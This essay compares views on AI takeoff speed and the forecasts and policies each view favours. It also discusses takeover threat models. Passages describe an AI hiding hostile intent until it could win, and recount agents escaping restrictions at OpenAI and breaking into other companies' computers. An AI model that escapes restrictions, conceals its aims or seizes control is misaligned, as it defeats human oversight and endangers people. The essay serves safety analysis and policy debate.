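Trends still show where fast progress is heading, but the dates depend heavily on how much it accelerates. A gain of 56 points takes four years at a constant 14 points a year, two and a half years if the pace doubles every two years, and about 23 months if it doubles every year. This position gives reason to measure how much AI speeds up research, protect models from theft and prepare to slow down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now do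 leading AI research, while copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. Human supervisors could not check that much work by hand.

If generality has a threshold, as Ruthenis and Deutsch believe, nobody can tell from the abilities of systems below it when one will cross it. Ruthenis thinks the change might take only a few steps of a single training run. Test scores would not predict it, but researchers might find the new machinery inside a network while it was still weak. His position is a reason to look for that machinery and to work on theory, because a safety method would have to work the first time anyone used it on a system above the threshold.

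Deutsch also believes in a threshold, but he thinks an AGI would be a person and that forcing it to serve fixed goals would be slavery. He recommends giving it rights and an education, as a free society does for its other new members.

Byrnes's position gives forecasters the least evidence to use. He expects takeoff to depend on a learning algorithm that nobody has found, and trends in LLMs cannot show when somebody will find it. Once the resulting AI is clearly relevant to AGI, he expects takeoff to take two years at most. Safety methods for LLMs may not work on this AI, since LLMs get many of their habits from imitating people and it would not. Byrnes therefore studies how the human brain produces social instincts such as compassion, in the hope that engineers could build something similar into an AI. Researchers can start this work before anyone has the algorithm.

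| Position | Expected takeoff | Warning | Can trends forecast it? | Safety work it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought cannot be computed | None | Does not arise | No, only narrower abilities | Preventing misuse and overreliance |
| Difference in degree, smooth progress | Many years | Years | Yes | Testing and repairing present systems |
| Smooth but very fast progress | Months to a few years | Months | The direction, but not a reliable date | Measuring AI's part in research, security, readiness to pause |
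| Generality has a threshold | Abrupt, perhaps within one training run | Little or none from test scores | No | Theory, and looking for the new machinery inside networks |
| A new algorithm is missing | 0–2 years after the new AI is clearly relevant | Two years at most, perhaps none | No | Working out in advance what such an AI would want |

### One critical try

These positions also differ on whether people could learn from their mistakes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. Part of their argument is that humanity gets only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals, because nobody would survive a failed attempt.

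Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this depends on an intelligence explosion, which the book hardly defends. She argued that people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even when it is fairly fast. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, quotes her review at length in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

Harms answers that even on a smooth path, some AI will be the first able to take over the world. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they still have only one chance. If a weaker AI tries to seize power and fails, people will learn something useful, but they will still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He adds that the AIs in the book's takeover story cannot improve themselves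 much. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

In a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get the first critical try right, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can, for example, produce and study small-scale versions of the failures they fear. He worried that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they go ahead.

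Suppose developers get only one try at building the critical system, and would have an 80 percent chance of a fatal mistake if they built it today. If each generation of weaker systems they study first removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk falls to 47 percent after five generations and about 10 percent after twenty. If nothing they learn carries over to the critical system, the risk stays at 80 percent no matter how many generations they study.

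Ruthenis argues that safeguards tuned on systems below his threshold will fail above it, because the system will think in ways that researchers' tools cannot interpret and will try strategies it had never considered. He also did not expect systems below the threshold to be good enough at research to help people prepare, though recent proofs by AI make that view harder to defend.

Harms has a similar worry that doesn't depend on a threshold. An AI with no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting to do so. The first AI with a real chance may therefore also be the first to plot, and tests on earlier AIs would not have revealed the problem.

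But the ability to take over also comes in degrees, which supports Collier's view. If progress is smooth, the first AI with any chance of success will have a small one. An AI that tried with a 5 percent chance would probably fail, and people would discover that they had built something hostile. A more patient AI would wait. The book describes a possible world in which thousands of superhuman AIs wait for the day they calculate that they can win. So whether people get a second chance depends partly on whether AI systems act too early.

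Some AI systems have already misbehaved where people could catch them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' computers by July. The episode gave researchers real failures to study, as Collier would expect, though these agents were not trying to conquer the world.

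A warning helps only if people hear it and respond. By the same account, OpenAI did not disclose the escapes until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that they were much worse than its first announcements had implied. In a one-year takeoff, a delay of two or three months would use up about a fifth of the time available. Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but that none is blatant enough to make most developers change course.

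### Policies that assume visible progress

AI safety policies often rely on capability thresholds. A company or government tests each new model and requires stronger precautions once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Other policies assume that a dangerous model needs an enormous amount of computing, so inspectors can find it by watching large data centers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumed that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

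Neither kind of policy would prevent Byrnes's scenario. He expects training the new AI to take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 500 times below the European threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much stricter rule, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier said that policies like this would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would not affect most people. But eight H100s, which the rule would allow without monitoring, could finish Byrnes's training run in about 29 days at full speed.

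Capability thresholds fail in his scenario because they work only if a test sets off the alarm some time before a dangerous system arrives, and a single training run might leave almost no time. Earlier versions would have scored below existing LLMs, so they would not have set off the alarm.

Monitoring would still help if Greenblatt is right that the first versions of a new method would run on huge clusters of chips. It would fail only if the method were efficient from the start. Governments could instead try to restrict research on new algorithms, but this would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have nothing like chips to count, and a small group could do the work with a few rented computers.

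Applying a threshold is difficult even when progress is gradual and visible. Anthropic first released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a "voluntary framework", in September 2023, and issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026. Cotra summarizes the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress as two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI's own contribution rather than more computing or other inputs.

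Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. In early November it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic wrote in its November 9 safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold.

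Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true. The safety report assessed only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the statement to investors also took account of the progress Anthropic expected from later models. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could declare it met before any one model had shown the full effect. A threshold based only on tests of finished models would not yet have been met.

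However, only about a week passed between "may imminently meet" and "have met", which left very little time to prepare. The company also makes the decision itself, under a policy that it can rewrite. A threshold based on the pace of progress is also weak because measuring that pace takes months of results. METR needed about a year of scores to establish that Anthropic had sped up. If a single training run produced a leap, it would be over before anybody could measure the change in pace.

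### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

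In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, all the forecasters expected the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers chose to slow down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts before 2028. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that their dates for AI surpassing top experts ranged from September 2027 to September 2028.

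Their views had changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic did the most to change their minds. They calculated from it that AI had been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November.

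They made several simple extrapolations. If AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, keeps growing at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. A fuller model, which also includes AI's effect on its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's result, and a later date when they also require the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

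These methods extend trends, some of which are straight lines, and none requires a threshold or an undiscovered algorithm. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several rely on data from one company, Anthropic. If its recent pace proves temporary, those estimates will be wrong together.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some other experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz was more cautious and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Still, he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

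Christiano's warning attracted the most attention, partly because he had recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave it as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said there was "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" and confirmed that he meant AI taking over or disempowering humanity. He put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. So he thinks a takeover within a year is unlikely but still considers the risk unacceptably high.

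He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued without slowing. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them much. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the two figures together imply at least a 30 percent chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is for the eventual outcome, so it doesn't conflict with the 10 percent for one year.

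Christiano mainly worries that developers might need to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion and be unable to. He thinks their security is too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful model or the methods behind it, and if either were stolen, delaying the model's use would achieve little. He also doubts that they could reliably tell when things were going wrong. He therefore wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research, saying of that work, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

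Such short timelines change which safety work seems worthwhile. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028 and argues that most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He wants them to press AI companies and the state of California for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack. He recommends that technical researchers measure AI's progress, gather evidence of misbehavior and learn to control the first automated researchers.

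If Jurkovic is wrong about the date, a field that followed his advice would have neglected work that takes several years, such as the theory Ruthenis's position calls for. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and have a fallback if they happen later.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

One reason to take early dates seriously is that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically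 took six to 18.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
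| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about the two tests, and he still missed badly on both. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. Suppose a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months. It reaches 4 percent after six months and 32 percent after two years. Someone who sees only the first two scores and expects another 2 percentage points every six months will predict 10 percent at the two-year mark.

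Both mistakes can make smooth progress look like a leap, so Todd's results are not evidence of a discontinuity. They are stronger evidence against the expectation that progress would return to the slower trend. The forecast date for a famous mathematical problem was 28 years too late, but even that error reflects how people imagined such problems more than any sudden change in AI.

These errors are not a reliable guide to the next forecast either. Many of the misses amount to a single mistake, because one faster trend raised most of the measures at once. Todd says his own forecasts improved once he corrected it. Most forecasters were also right on one important subject, expecting no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

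By contrast, the scenario in *AI 2027* was slightly too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent after more results arrived. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

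So far, forecasts that assumed smooth but very fast progress have been more accurate than those that assumed a moderate pace. Byrnes's forecast cannot be tested in the same way, because he predicted a breakthrough that could come at any time in a long period that has barely begun.

### Alarm without a leap

Christiano is the best-known gradualist, yet he is now more worried about the coming year than some people who expect a leap. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, while Byrnes thought in 2025 that the new kind of AI he expects was probably 5 to 25 years away. Gradual progress could reach a dangerous level very soon, even if a leap is far off.

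If Christiano's early date proved right, takeoff might be fast even by his own test, which counts it as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output now grows by about 3 percent a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2028, there would not have been time for a four-year doubling first, even if every advance in the laboratories had followed the trend.

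Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes three predictions that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon automate AI research, then surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, and then rapidly transform the world. He notes that each prediction combines a claim about AI's direction with a claim about its speed and scale, so a person can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

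Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, discussed the future with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more capable than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They still agreed that the world needs a workable plan, because even a 20 percent chance of such an upheaval within about two years justifies one.

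In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith observes that almost every conversation he hears about AI safety is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He questions this focus, arguing that the dangers do not depend on an intelligence explosion.

The events of 2026 support him. As Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount, Anthropic found by March that one of its models could break into computers as skillfully as a national government's hackers. The attacks by OpenAI's agents came a few months later. None of this required an AI far beyond human level. Even if a company stopped all work on self-improving AI, the models it had already released could still help a criminal attack a power grid.

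An explosion would still make these dangers harder to handle. Defenders would have time to repair many of the weaknesses that AI finds if the ability to attack computers doubled in two years, but probably not if it doubled in a month, even with AI's help. Better computer security and tighter limits on what agents may do are worth having under any of the five positions, but they might not stop a superintelligence.
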